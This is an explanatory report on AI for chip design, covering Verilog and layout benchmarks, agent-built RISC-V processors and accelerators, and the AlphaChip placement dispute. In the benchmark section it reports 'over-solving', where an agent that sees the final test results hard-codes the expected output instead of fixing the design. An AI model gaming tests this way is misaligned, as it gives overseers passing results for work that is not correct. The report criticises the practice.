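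Nvidia created Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems (CVDP) in response to this. About 35 hardware engineers wrote problems in 13 categories, including completing and modifying RTL, connecting existing modules, fixing bugs, writing testbenches and answering questions about code. Of the 783 problems in the June 2025 release, 617 require a single answer, and 166 give an agent a small project folder and tools. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the single-answer code problems, solving 34% overall. It solved 53% of the debugging problems and 48% of those that required turning a specification into RTL, but only 6% of those that required writing the part of a testbench that checks outputs.

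Newer CVDP scores are hard to compare because researchers test different parts of the benchmark. *ChipCraftBrain* (2026) covers only 302 of the 783 problems, partly because many testbench problems need a commercial simulator from Cadence. In *RTL-Interact* (2026), a specialised 32-billion-parameter model with tools reached 48.7% at pass@1 and 68.9% at pass@5. Wu and colleagues measured 95.7% for GPT-5.6 Terra, but only on problems that involve turning a specification into RTL, and after correcting inconsistent specifications. CVDP 1.1.0 came out in June 2026. According to *Summary and key improvements in CVDP 1.1.0*, by the industry group Si2, it adds 100 larger problems and problems with planted bugs, taken from more than 40 open-source projects. Si2 is also setting up a shared leaderboard.

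ChipBench, from early 2026, has 44 modules to write, 89 faulty modules to repair and 132 reference models to write in languages such as Python. Engineers check the RTL against a reference model, which is a program that predicts what the circuit should do. The modules average 62 lines and have about 14 times as many cells as those in VerilogEval. Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Flash tied for the best single-model score for writing modules, 30.7%, and a team of agents called MAGE reached 37.4%.

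The difference between MAGE and Claude 4.5 Opus is smaller than it looks, at about two modules. Yu, Zhou and colleagues give three categories equal weight in the overall score, although one has only six modules, so each of those six is worth 5.6 percentage points.

PDAgent-Bench, from June 2026, moves from RTL to layout. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PDAGENT-BENCH*, collected 353 tasks that test five abilities:

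- knowledge of layout and timing (90 questions)
- understanding of tool reports and timing paths (22 tasks)
- finding the cause of a problem (21 tasks)
- writing scripts for commercial EDA tools (210 tasks)
- running the whole flow from RTL to layout (10 designs)

The best models scored 83% on the knowledge questions and 76% on finding causes. On scripts for the two main place-and-route programs, the best model, GPT-5.5, scored only 46% and 42%. Most of its errors were small. Of its 52 failures with Cadence's program, 48 used the right command with wrong or missing options, or left out a step. In one script, it wrote `-report_dir` instead of `-outDir`. The script doesn't work as written, though an engineer with the manual open might fix it in a minute.

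For the ten full designs, Li and colleagues gave an agent a library of scripts and advice from experienced engineers. Six designs met their timing and had no violations of the factory's geometric rules. The other four included the larger processors and accelerators. Without the library, the agent failed in the first stages.

The next table compares the scores. Two of the rows show work by Yu, Deng and colleagues at Nvidia, who let their agent see the final test results while it was still working. Their *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026) used GPT-5.3.

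| Benchmark | Best score at release | High score from 2026 | Conditions of the 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval v2 | 63%, GPT-4o | 99.4%, GPT-5.6 Terra | tools, hidden reference |
| RTLLM v2 | about 65%, GPT-4o, measured later | 98.0%, GPT-5.6 Terra | tools, hidden reference |
| CVDP | 34%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.7%, GPT-5.6 Terra | one category, corrected specifications |
| CVDP | as above | 100%, GPT-5.3 agent | nine categories, test results visible |
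| ChipBench, writing modules | 31% for one model, 37% for MAGE | 100%, GPT-5.3 agent | test results visible, one faulty problem counted as solved |
| PDAgent-Bench, scripts | 46% and 42%, GPT-5.5 | the same | June 2026 release |

### Leaked answers

A benchmark is contaminated if its problems or solutions were in the model's training data, which can inflate the score. The risk is greatest for old, public tests. VerilogEval follows the style of a popular exercise website, and many students have posted their solutions to such exercises. ChipBench takes its modules from open-source processors and programming-contest sites, so a model may have seen some of them too.

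Nvidia's engineers wrote the original CVDP problems from scratch, and the company doesn't publish the solutions. The new problems in version 1.1.0 come from public projects, so a model may have been trained on the correct code, without the planted bug. Bhadra keeps the scoring tests private and puts a unique random code, called a canary, in each specification. If a future model can reproduce the canary when it isn't in the prompt, the specification was probably in the model's training data, but this doesn't show how much the leak raised the score.

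Secrecy also makes a benchmark's tests harder to check. Bhadra wanted to assess the quality of CVDP's tests, which requires a correct design to start from, but he found no usable solution for any of the 302 problems he inspected.

### Faulty answers and weak tests

A benchmark's reference solutions can be wrong. RTLLM's reference divider should return 1 for 123 ÷ 123 but returns a different number, so it fails the benchmark's own test. In other cases, the specification describes one behaviour and the tests expect another, so a model that follows the specification is marked wrong.

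Pinckney and colleagues started with 1,313 CVDP problems and dropped 78 because the reference solution failed the tests or the unfinished starting code passed them. They dropped another 452 after a language model rated the problems for ambiguity and consistency. This raised scores on the single-answer problems by about 3 percentage points on average, so some of the models' apparent failures had been faults in the questions.

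A weak testbench does the opposite and lets faulty designs pass. Engineers can measure this with mutation testing, in which they plant small faults in a correct design and count how many the testbench catches. For the counter, one mutant might count down instead of up and another might return to 0 after 7. The seven-tick testbench from the previous section would catch the first and miss the second, for a score of 50%.

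Bhadra applied this method to 46 RTLLM designs. Their testbenches caught 440 of 775 mutants, or 57%. Thirty-three of the 46 testbenches fell short of his 95% standard, and the one for an 8-bit adder passed a version whose sum output was inverted. Tests were weakest for the one-third of designs with the most mutants, where the median detection rate was 61%. Bhadra first reported that all 60 testbenches in his own benchmark met the standard, then found errors in his method and reduced the number to 46.

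Given these figures, a difference of a few percentage points between two models on RTLLM is very weak evidence that one is better. The figures don't mean that 43% of the AI-written designs that passed RTLLM are wrong, because models don't make mistakes in the same proportions as a program that inserts them deliberately, and a correct design passes even a poor test.

A test's settings can affect the results as much as its problems do. Bhadra first limited each answer to 4,096 tokens, and some models reached the limit before writing any code. When he repeated the test with a limit of 16,384 tokens, one model went from 28 solved problems to 43 and from fifth place to first. He had also improved the program that reads the answers between the two tests, so the higher limit may not explain the whole change.

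PDAgent-Bench uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to mark answers to its open-ended questions against a list of expected points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also came first on the knowledge questions, but when three engineers marked the answers, GPT-5.1 came out slightly ahead. The engineers' scores were mostly close to Claude's, so the automatic marking is accurate enough to show large differences between models but not to pick a winner.

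### One answer or an agent with tools

An agent can test and correct its work, unlike a model that gives a single answer. Wizwand's *Verilog generation on CVDP cid03*, a page that collects published results, lists GPT-5.5 at 44% in May 2026 on CVDP's specification-to-RTL problems. With tools, the newer GPT-5.6 Terra reached the 95.7% in the table. Part of the difference comes from the newer model and the corrected specifications, but much of it probably comes from the tools.

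The information an agent may see while it works is just as important. Yu, Deng and colleagues tested an agent that read the simulator's messages and error reports from the same tests that decided its final score. It had solved 48% of all problems after the first round and eventually solved them all, although the hardest category took 82 rounds. The whole run used 210 million tokens, 97% of them on CVDP.

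Suppose the harness reports that the counter showed 0 on the eighth tick when it should have shown 8. The agent can widen the counter to four bits, or it can add a line that outputs 8 on that tick. Both changes remove the error. Yu, Deng and colleagues call the second fix over-solving and warn that existing benchmarks generally can't detect it. They recommend separate hidden tests for the final score. *When to Test, Repair, or Regenerate* (2026) lists several other agents that, like theirs, use a benchmark's own testbench or the outputs of its reference design during repair. An engineer working on a new block wouldn't have either.

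Wu and colleagues test models under conditions closer to an engineer's. Their agents write their own tests and have up to 60 turns, and the reference stays hidden until the agents submit. GPT-5.6 Terra still scored between 95.7% and 99.4% on the three older benchmarks, so its high scores don't depend on seeing the final tests. On 60 harder problems that the researchers built, from fields such as cryptography and signal processing, it scored 85%, and the best model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scored 88%.

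### What a score predicts

A high score under these conditions is good evidence that a model can write a short module from a clear specification, but much weaker evidence that it can design a whole chip. If a model had a 99% chance of getting each module right, and its errors were independent, a design with 100 modules would have only a 37% chance of being free of errors. The modules also have to work together. Yu, Zhou and colleagues found that every model they tried failed to write a complete design with several levels of modules, so ChipBench provides the lower-level modules and tests models only on writing the top one. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and agents have since built complete processors, as the next section describes.

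Some researchers now test new circuits inside a working system. In *CHIA*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) had agents add features to BOOM, an open-source processor, and then ran a standard set of programs on it from start to finish. The processor executed more than 25 trillion instructions correctly. This is a much better test of whether the parts work together than feeding a thousand random inputs to one module, although it takes much more computing and still can't cover every state.

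Writing new RTL is also only part of the job, and models do less well at verification. In tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra wrote correct circuits for 99.4% of the VerilogEval problems, but its testbenches exercised only 71% of the lines in its own code on average. A benchmark has a hidden reference to confirm that the circuits are right, but engineers on a new project would have to check the circuits themselves.

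Models still perform differently on tasks closer to daily design work. Bhadra gave seven models eight jobs on existing designs, such as reducing the power a working circuit uses or making it meet its target clock speed, and only Claude Opus 4.8 completed more than half. The benchmark from Nvidia and ChipAgents, mentioned in the previous section, is also far from solved. *CLOSER-Bench* (2026) proposes a test that follows one objective through several stages of the design flow, but its main experiment is still to come, and agents already solve several of its pilot tasks completely.

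None of these scores measures how many hours an engineer saves, because a module that passes may still take a day to review and one that fails may need only one corrected line. A chip company can get a better estimate by testing the agent on one of its own finished projects that was never public. It can give the agent the original specification, hide the project's tests until the agent submits its design, and record how long its engineers then need to make the result usable.

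## Taking a design from specification to layout with an AI agent

An agent that takes a design from specification to layout has to work through the whole flow in order and go back when a late step exposes a bad early choice. Research on agents for chip design is growing quickly. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Electronic Design Automation*, found 115 systems: 1 from 2023, 25 from 2024, 46 from 2025 and 43 from the first eight months of 2026. Commercial agents cover parts of this work. Synopsys describes one that writes RTL and testbenches and then runs verification tools repeatedly.

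Verkor has published one of the most detailed accounts of a complete run. In December 2025 its agent, Design Conductor, built a small RISC-V processor named VerCore. Verkor's March 2026 paper includes excerpts from the agent's plans, scripts and debugging notes.

### From a request to a plan

In 219 words, Verkor requested a processor core that runs the basic 32-bit RISC-V instructions and multiplication, with a five-stage pipeline. Such a pipeline can work on five instructions at once, each one stage behind the one before it. The stages are fetching the instruction, decoding it, calculating, accessing memory and storing the result.

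The LessWrong post *An agent autonomously builds a 1.5 GHz Linux-capable RISC-V CPU* reproduces the full request given to the agent. The request set a target clock rate of 1.6 GHz and allowed an average of at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction. Within those limits, the agent had to maximise the design's score on CoreMark, a standard test program for small processors. It had to compare the design with Spike, a RISC-V simulator, and use OpenROAD for the layout. The request also named the PDK, ASAP7, which is an academic kit that imitates a 7-nanometre process but that no factory uses for production.

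Some details in the request take experience to write. One is the instruction to assume that input signals arrive 70% of the way into each clock period. At 1.6 GHz a period lasts 625 picoseconds, so any logic that uses an input has only about 188 picoseconds left.

Besides the 219 words, Krishna and colleagues supplied Design Conductor with Spike, the RISC-V manuals and a compiler, and the agent has its own store of chip design knowledge. The manuals define what every instruction must do, and few new circuits come with such a complete specification.

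The agent first wrote a design proposal that described each pipeline stage and the signals between them. It then started a subagent, a second session of itself, to review the proposal. The subagent traced seven short scenarios for the multiplier tick by tick, such as a multiplication followed by an addition that needs its result. It found no critical problems, two major concerns and three minor ones. The agent kept revising the proposal during the project, even after seeing timing results from the finished layout.

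### Writing and testing the modules

Next, the agent wrote the RTL one module at a time, each with its own testbench, and fixed every module until it passed. It then joined the modules and ran whole programs, including CoreMark and an MD5 checksum program, on both the simulated processor and Spike. Another testbench compared the registers and memory accesses of the two.

Because other people wrote Spike, it can expose a misreading of the specification that the agent has also built into its own tests. A new kind of circuit may have no such reference, so someone would have to write one first.

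When the two disagreed, the agent used the simulator's recording of how each signal changed over time. These recordings can reach hundreds of gigabytes for large chips, far more than a language model can read. The agent converted the recording to a table and wrote short Python programs to search it.

### Debugging a failed jump

For example, one bug in VerCore showed up at the third register write in a test program. The write should have put the hexadecimal value 0x3224 into register x2, but the simulated processor put 0x300c into register x5.

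The agent extracted 403 signals from the recording and traced the wrong write to the instruction at address 0x200c. The instruction just before it, at 0x2008, was a jump to 0x2020, so the program should have skipped 0x200c.

The processor had fetched that instruction because a pipeline fetches the next instruction before it knows whether the current one is a jump. This normally saves time, but after a jump the processor has to flush the pipeline, which means cancelling the instructions it fetched by mistake so that they don't write anything.

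The recording showed the jump in the calculation stage with the correct target. One tick later, the unwanted instruction entered the same stage, still active, and two ticks after that it wrote its result. The processor had recognised the jump but failed to flush the unwanted instruction. The agent's proposal had called for this flush, so the error was in the RTL. Tests of single modules can easily miss such a bug because it lies in the connection between stages. The agent found the faulty flush logic, changed it and reran the tests.

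### Meeting the clock

Once all the test programs passed, the agent ran synthesis and place and route, read the timing reports and changed the RTL where signals arrived too late. Each change can break something that worked before, so the functional tests have to run again. Each step also depends on files from earlier ones. Liu and colleagues point out that an outdated timing constraints file can spoil a run even if the design is correct.

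The agent had to decide how early to handle branches, which are jumps that depend on a comparison. Handling them early wastes one clock tick when the program jumps, and handling them later wastes two. But the early version has to fit the comparison into an already busy stage, which may slow the clock. Suppose one instruction in ten is a branch that jumps, and the early version averages 1.2 ticks per instruction. The later version then averages 1.3, so it needs an 8% faster clock to match the early version's speed. The agent took both versions to layout and found that the early one could still meet its clock target.

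The agent sometimes treated Verilog as ordinary software and once reasoned that fewer dependent lines of code would give a faster circuit. In hardware, a single line that multiplies two numbers can become a long chain of gates, while twenty lines that each set a separate bit may all finish at once. In another case, the agent began a major change to the pipeline before looking for a simpler cause of a timing failure. The timing reports exposed these mistakes, but correcting them took extra time and tokens.

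### What VerCore achieved

After 12 hours, Design Conductor had built several versions of the processor. The fastest met timing at 1.48 GHz, 7.5% below the 1.6 GHz target, and scored 3,261 on CoreMark. Krishna and colleagues compare this score with that of a 1.2 GHz Intel Celeron laptop processor from 2011. VerCore covers 2,809 square micrometres, not counting the caches it would need in a real chip. Verkor ended the run after a set number of tokens, so the agent might have come closer to the target with more time.

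Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet* reports that a simulated VerCore can run a variant of uCLinux, a form of Linux for simple processors. It also reports that the design took "many tens of billions of tokens", but Krishna and colleagues use that figure for the amount of work a chip design agent must be able to handle, and they give no token count for VerCore.

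### Design Conductor 2.0

In May 2026 Verkor presented a rebuilt version of the agent, which used models released in April. Its largest project was VerTQ, the accelerator with compressed storage described in the first section. VerTQ uses Google's TurboQuant compression method and does part of the language model's calculations without decompressing the data.

Verkor's request for VerTQ was about a page long. It specified the FPGA, a clock rate of 125 MHz, the number formats and the block's place in front of the memory, and excluded error handling. Verkor also supplied the TurboQuant papers and a working software version. Over about 80 hours, the agent chose an architecture, wrote and tested the RTL, connected the simulated circuit to software that runs language models, and completed a layout for the FPGA at the requested clock rate. The version with 5,129 floating-point units would occupy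 an estimated 5.7 square millimetres in TSMC's 16-nanometre manufacturing process.

Krishna and colleagues describe three other designs. One is an encryption circuit that processes more than 400 gigabits per second in an ASAP7 layout. Another adds or subtracts floating-point numbers at 896 MHz on an FPGA. For the third, the agent modified an open-source network switch to add up numbers from several computers as they pass through, which speeds up AI training. The table compares the projects, with hours calculated from the relative run times in the paper.

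| Design | Token cost (VerCore = 1) | Run time |
|---|---|---|
| VerCore processor | 1 | 12 hours |
| Network switch | 0.8 | about 4 hours |
| Floating-point adder | 2.1 | about 9 hours |
| Encryption circuit | 4 | about 48 hours |
| VerTQ accelerator | 12 | about 80 hours |

The adder is a tiny circuit, yet it cost twice as much as the processor. Most of the effort went into tests, including 918,000 test cases with awkward and random numbers. Across the designs, verification and timing closure used the most tokens. The switch cost the least, and a person had done the most planning for it. Its request described the packet format, counters and buffers in detail.

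VerTQ was harder to check than VerCore because it rounds numbers slightly differently from the software version. The agent had to trace each discrepancy to find out whether it was harmless. Most were, but one came from a fault in the circuit that calculates exponentials, which the agent fixed by replacing the formula. Verkor tested VerTQ with data from all 36 layers of a small language model, but it had too few simulation servers to use more than 64 tokens of text, so longer texts could still expose faults.

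Krishna and colleagues write that the new version sometimes aims for an unrealistic clock rate, or rewrites RTL when a small change to a layout script would be enough. When asked how many floating-point units a design had, it sometimes took 20 minutes to recheck the entire code for an answer it already had.

### How strong the evidence is

Verkor sells this technology and, according to the LessWrong post, says it is working with several of the ten largest companies that design chips without owning factories. The agent's internal design is secret, and the papers don't name the models, so outsiders can't repeat the runs.

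Hsu, an independent researcher, got a similar result with public tools in *From Natural Language to a 1.55GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*. Hsu gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 written specifications of 50 to 100 lines, and the agent built a simple processor and then a five-stage one. When the agent reused the five-stage RTL on ASAP7, the design reached 1.50 GHz on the first attempt. Four runs took 2 hours and 34 minutes and would have cost $9.80 at public token prices. The 1.55 GHz in the title is the estimated maximum from a run that missed a stricter target.

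Hsu's processor has no multiplier and loses two clock cycles on each taken branch, so it is easier to design than VerCore. It also passed only 40 short tests, though Hsu ran them on both the RTL and the gates of the finished layout. Still, the result shows that a small processor can reach about 1.5 GHz on ASAP7 without Verkor's system.

A single success is also weak evidence of how often an agent succeeds. According to *LACE* (2026), a paper on adding instructions to existing processors, no current method can generate systems as large as a RISC-V processor "with high success rates". The RTL of one open core is more than 243,000 tokens long, and many models can't read that much at once. In response to concerns about size, Krishna and colleagues say that their agent stores information about the code in memory and that it fixed bugs in a much larger processor with a 13-stage pipeline, but they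 don't report how often it failed. Hsu mentions a separate series of ten runs that all reached a layout without rule violations, with an average of 2.8 RTL bugs along the way.

Some people in the industry pointed out that the models behind Design Conductor may have been trained on open RISC-V cores, in which case VerCore would be partly the product of memorization. Krishna and colleagues call this objection specious. They also write that, as far as they know, nobody had built hardware like VerTQ before.

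VerTQ only partly answers the objection. Google publicised TurboQuant on 24 March 2026 and the models came out in April, so their training data very probably contained no finished TurboQuant chip for the agent to copy. However, VerTQ contains many familiar parts, such as floating-point units, and the agent could consult working software for the unfamiliar ones. VerTQ also came from newer models and a rebuilt agent, so it can't show how much of VerCore came from memory. Verkor has said it will release VerCore's RTL, which would let others compare it with existing cores.

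The papers report an ASAP7 layout for VerCore and an FPGA layout for VerTQ, but no manufactured chip and no test of VerTQ on a physical FPGA. A layout made with an academic kit such as ASAP7 avoids many of the problems that engineers must solve before tape-out.

### A manufactured processor from 2023

*Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (Cheng, Jin and colleagues, 2023) reported an AI-designed RISC-V processor that had been manufactured, so Tom's Hardware was wrong to write that no AI-designed chip had yet been made in silicon. The processor ran Linux at 300 MHz and was about as fast as Intel's 80486SX from 1991.

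Their method used no language model and no written specification, only examples of inputs and correct outputs. For each output bit, the program starts by guessing that the bit is always 0 or always 1. If the examples contradict the guess, it picks an input bit x and splits the function F into two smaller ones:

F = (not x) · F₀ + x · F₁

Here F₀ is the function when x is 0, and F₁ is the function when x is 1. The program then repeats the process on F₀ and F₁. For the lowest bit of the 4-bit counter, it might first split on the reset input. When reset is on, the bit's next value is always 0, so that part is finished. When reset is off, the next value depends on the current one, so the program splits on the current value and finds that 0 becomes 1 and 1 becomes 0.

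The program also merges parts that behave identically, because the full tree for a processor would be impossibly large. It produced the processor's logic in less than five hours, while Cheng and colleagues put the design time for a comparable human-made processor at about 5,000 working hours. But the method requires an existing source of correct outputs, and random examples may miss rare cases. An output that is 1 for only one input in a trillion will almost certainly look like a constant 0. Language model agents can instead work from manuals and ordinary requests, so they are useful for many more projects.

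### Keeping an engineer in the loop

Other researchers have an engineer supervise the agent while it works. In *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification*, Mohammed (2025) built an agent that divides a processor into components, writes and tests each one, and proposes a fix when a test fails. An engineer must approve the fix or edit the code. The agent completed two simple processors, using about a million tokens on each, and Mohammed ran one on an FPGA.

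The agent wrote individual modules well but had trouble keeping them consistent with each other. In some designs, for example, the module that decoded instructions used different codes from the module that carried them out. If one uses code 3 for subtraction and the other uses it for a logical AND, both can pass their own tests, but the processor will calculate the wrong result. Mohammed calls this weakness the "semantic cohesion gap" and reduced it by keeping all the codes in a single shared file. Design Conductor's flush bug also came from how modules interacted, and that agent traced it without help, so newer systems have at least partly overcome this weakness.

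*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (Itoh and Kadomoto, October 2026) reports a more ambitious design. Under human supervision, agents turned a very simple processor into one that can handle three instructions per clock cycle and run them out of order when some have to wait. On an FPGA board, it ran at 130 MHz and scored 5.61 CoreMark points per megahertz. VerCore scored 2.2, but its pipeline is much simpler.

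The new processor does 12% more work per clock cycle than NaxRiscv, a human-designed open-source processor, but uses more than twice as many FPGA logic cells. The comparison is rough because NaxRiscv's published results come from a faster grade of FPGA and different memory settings.

Itoh and Kadomoto counted the work behind three of the final improvements. A person sent 11 messages to a coordinating agent, which assigned 18 tasks to other agents and reviewed their work 24 times. The agents ran 115 simulations and 40 FPGA layouts and tested two versions on the board. The person set the goals, suggested major changes such as out-of-order execution, approved the work and decided when to stop.

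Testing on the board also revealed a problem that a short test had missed. One version of the processor used fewer ticks than the old one over 10 repetitions of CoreMark, but about 10% more over 8,000, so the agent rejected it. A full simulation confirmed the result more than three hours later.

Another agent found that the processor suddenly slowed down at repetition 238. Part of the circuit predicts whether an instruction that reads memory should wait for earlier writes. After one wrong prediction, it could make an instruction wait every time, so the processor could not detect that waiting was unnecessary. The agents changed the circuit so that it could leave this state.

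Testing with CoreMark took 24.5 minutes on the FPGA, including the layout, and 3.9 hours in simulation. An agent that tries dozens of versions can therefore use longer and more realistic tests.

### Where a person still decides

Even when no one intervenes during a run, people decide what the agent should aim for. In *From Seed to BLOOM*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) had agents improve BOOM, the open-source processor from their earlier work, without human help. At first the agents only had to increase the number of instructions per clock cycle. One version achieved a 74% increase, but its slowest path became 2.5 times as long, so at its highest clock rate it would have been about 30% slower than the original.

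The researchers then changed the goal to the actual time per instruction. The best design, BLOOM, was 33% larger than the original and 2.34 times as fast in SkyWater's 130-nanometre process. The final run took less than a month, after many months of work on the system that directed the agents. People also chose the test programs and helped with a few complex bugs.

When Cui and colleagues tried the design in a commercial 16-nanometre process, its slowest path was about 14% longer than the original's, which would reduce the speedup to roughly 1.6 times. The agents couldn't correct this because they weren't allowed to see the PDK's timing results under the factory's confidentiality rules. An engineer with access to those results would have to guide the next changes.

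Krishna and colleagues at Verkor had a similar experience with goals. When they left out the limit on ticks per instruction, Design Conductor sometimes built a much slower processor. When they included the limit, the agent added a counter to its testbench to measure its progress. A person has to know which quantities matter and state them in a form the agent can measure.

People also have to review the result. Tom's Hardware reports Verkor's estimate that a production chip would still need five to ten experts to guide the agent. Krishna and colleagues predict that teams with such agents will be able to tape out the most complex chips in 3 to 6 months instead of 18 to 36, but they have not yet shown this on a commercial chip. Human review may be an obstacle. It became the main bottleneck with the second version of Design Conductor, and the only remedy they had found was for designers to think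 through the power, performance and area limits before the run begins.

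## Improving circuits and layouts by automated search

A working circuit may still be larger or slower than it has to be, or use more power than it needs. Optimisation is the search for a better version of a working design. A program proposes variants, a tool scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. This process suits computers well because a program can try thousands of variants overnight and needs only a score for each.

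When a search rewrites a circuit, the main danger is that a variant may no longer do the same job as the original, so every variant needs an equivalence check. Layout search is safer in this respect because moving a component doesn't change its connections. A bad layout may be slow or impossible to wire, but it still describes the same circuit.

### The placement problem

Placement means choosing a position for every component of a block. Each component is either a macro, which is a large ready-made part, usually a memory, or a standard cell, which is a small logic gate that synthesis selects from a library. A block of a Google TPU can contain a few hundred macros and millions of standard cells. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) calculated in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* that 1,000 groups of components can occupy 1,000 positions in more than 10^2,500 ways.

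Engineers judge a placement by the finished chip's power, speed and area, but an EDA tool can take up to 72 hours to evaluate one placement. At that rate, evaluating 10,000 placements one after another would take 82 years. Search programs therefore use a quick estimate, called a proxy, instead.

The most common proxy is half-perimeter wirelength. A net is a set of pins that a wire must connect. The program draws the smallest rectangle around the pins and adds its width to its height:

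HPWL = (max x − min x) + (max y − min y)

For pins at (1,1), (4,5) and (6,2), the width is 6 − 1 = 5 and the height is 5 − 1 = 4, so the HPWL is 9. If the search moves the third pin's component so that the pin lies at (4,2), the width shrinks to 3 and the HPWL to 7. Mirhoseini and colleagues add 1 to both the width and the height, which gives 11 for the original placement. This doesn't affect the search, because it adds the same amount to every placement.

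For two or three pins, the HPWL equals the length of the shortest wire that connects them running only horizontally and vertically. With more pins, it can be lower than that length. For example, four pins at the corners of a square with sides of 1 have an HPWL of 2, but connecting them takes at least 3 units of wire.

### One cost for three goals

Short wires alone would pull everything into a tight cluster with no room for the wires. Google's method therefore adds two penalties:

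cost = wirelength + λ × congestion + γ × density

Congestion estimates how much of the available wiring space the nets use in the most crowded tenth of the grid, and density measures how tightly the components are packed. The weights λ and γ determine how much extra wire is acceptable to relieve crowding. The 2021 paper sets both to 0.01. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, accepted by a journal in December 2025, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) set both to 0.5 for Google's public code, partly on advice from Google engineers.

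The search minimizes a score that does not include timing. Suppose a move shortens 100 wires by 1 unit each and lengthens one wire by 60. Total wire length falls by 40 units, so the search accepts the move. If the lengthened wire is on the slowest path, the chip now needs a slower clock.

The UCSD researchers' results for BlackParrot, an open-source processor with 220 macros, show that a placement's cost can be a poor predictor of the final result. The researchers completed the layout for each placement in a 45-nanometre process and added up how late the signals were, a measure called total negative slack.

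| Method | Proxy cost | Wire after routing | Total lateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 m | 3,013 ns |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 m | 1,487 ns |
| Cadence's commercial placer | 1.024 | 23.1 m | 356 ns |
| RePlAce, an academic placer | 1.151 | 26.9 m | 868 ns |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 m | 322 ns |

The placement with the best cost has the worst timing, and the human placement has the worst cost and the best timing.

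A result from one design could be an accident, so the researchers also compared 30 AlphaChip placements of a smaller processor, Ariane. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and 0 if they agree on half. The correlation between the cost and the length of the routed wires was 0.40, so the placement with the lower cost had shorter wires in about 70% of pairs. For total lateness the correlation was only 0.09, which means the rankings agreed on about 55% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. All 30 placements had fairly low costs, and a narrow range like this tends to weaken a correlation. The cost can probably still identify terrible placements, but it is a poor way to choose among decent ones.

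### How AlphaChip places a block

AlphaChip, which Google first described in 2020, treats placement as a game. It divides the block into a grid, typically about 30 by 30, and places the macros one at a time, starting with the largest. Before each move, it rules out positions where the macro would overlap another or make an area too dense. A neural network then gives each remaining position a probability, and the program picks one at random according to these probabilities.

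After the last macro is placed, a simpler program places the standard cells in a few thousand clusters, treating the connections as springs that pull the clusters together. AlphaChip then calculates the cost of the layout and uses its negative as the reward. Every earlier move has a reward of zero, so the network has to learn from many complete games which early positions lead to good layouts.

For the 2021 paper, Google pre-trained the network on 20 TPU blocks for 48 hours, then trained it for up to six hours on each new block. The researchers had first trained part of the network to predict the rewards of 10,000 finished placements, to help it recognise useful patterns in a circuit's connections.

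Mirhoseini and colleagues compared AlphaChip with RePlAce and with Google's own engineers on five TPU blocks. They describe its layouts as superior or comparable to the human ones in all key measures, but the results in their table are more mixed. AlphaChip's slowest path was less late than the engineers' on all five blocks, and its wires were shorter on three. But its total lateness was worse on three blocks, and its power use was worse on two. Its clearest advantage is time, since the engineers had spent several months on their layouts.

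### Use in Google's chips

CHIPS Alliance's *How Google is Applying Machine Learning to Macro Placement* reports on a Google presentation about TPU v4. Machine learning completed the placement in 24 hours, compared with six to eight weeks for an engineer. Its layout had 3% shorter wires than the engineer's but 23 more violations of the factory's design rules. Someone would have had to fix those violations before tape-out, so the total time saved was probably less than the difference in placement time.

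Google used AlphaChip for 10 blocks of TPU v5e, 15 of v5p and 25 of the sixth-generation Trillium. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* reports that it reduced wirelength on v5e by 3.2% compared with human experts. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that Google also used it for Axion, a general-purpose data-centre processor, and that the chip company MediaTek extended the method for its own chips. AlphaChip's two lead creators, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, have since founded a chip design company, the subject of Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence's Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future of Chip Design*.

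### The dispute over AlphaChip

Critics argue that Google compared AlphaChip with weak alternatives, above all a poor version of simulated annealing. This method from the 1980s starts with any arrangement and repeatedly makes a small change, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every improvement, and it has a probability of e^(−Δ/T) of keeping a change that worsens the layout's score by Δ. This lets it escape from arrangements that no single small change can improve. The "temperature" T falls during the run. A change that worsens the score by 0.005 has a 37% chance of being kept when T is 0.005, and a chance below 1% when T is 0.001.

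A second group at Google, working with outside researchers, gave annealing more kinds of moves and better starting positions, and reported that this version beat AlphaChip. Google declined to publish their paper. In 2023, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*.

In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, Markov (2024) draws on both studies. He argues that the 2021 paper left out essential steps, such as using component positions from a Synopsys tool to group the standard cells, and that five secret TPU blocks are too few when timing results vary so much. He also says Google may have pre-trained AlphaChip on designs similar to the test blocks, which outsiders can't rule out because the blocks are secret. Madden, a former co-chair of a professional group for design automation,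 told Communications of the ACM that he was troubled by Google's reluctance to use the field's public benchmarks.

Google's reply came from Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*. They object that the 2023 study:

- skipped pre-training, which they consider the method's main advantage
- used 26 programs to collect experience instead of 512, and 8 GPUs instead of 16
- stopped training before the results had levelled off
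- tested 45- and 12-nanometre designs, although Google works at 7 nanometres and below

Google reports a blind test from 2020 in which engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing which tool had produced them. AlphaChip beat one commercial placer by 13 blocks to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with ties on the rest. Software licences prevent Google from publishing the full comparison, so outsiders can't check it.

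Cheng, Kahng and colleagues answered these objections with new experiments in the updated study. They started from the pre-trained network that Google released in 2024, collected experience with 256 programs, doubled the recommended training and added 7-nanometre designs. On Google's public test design, their run of AlphaChip reached a lower cost than Google's published run, which suggests that they ran it properly.

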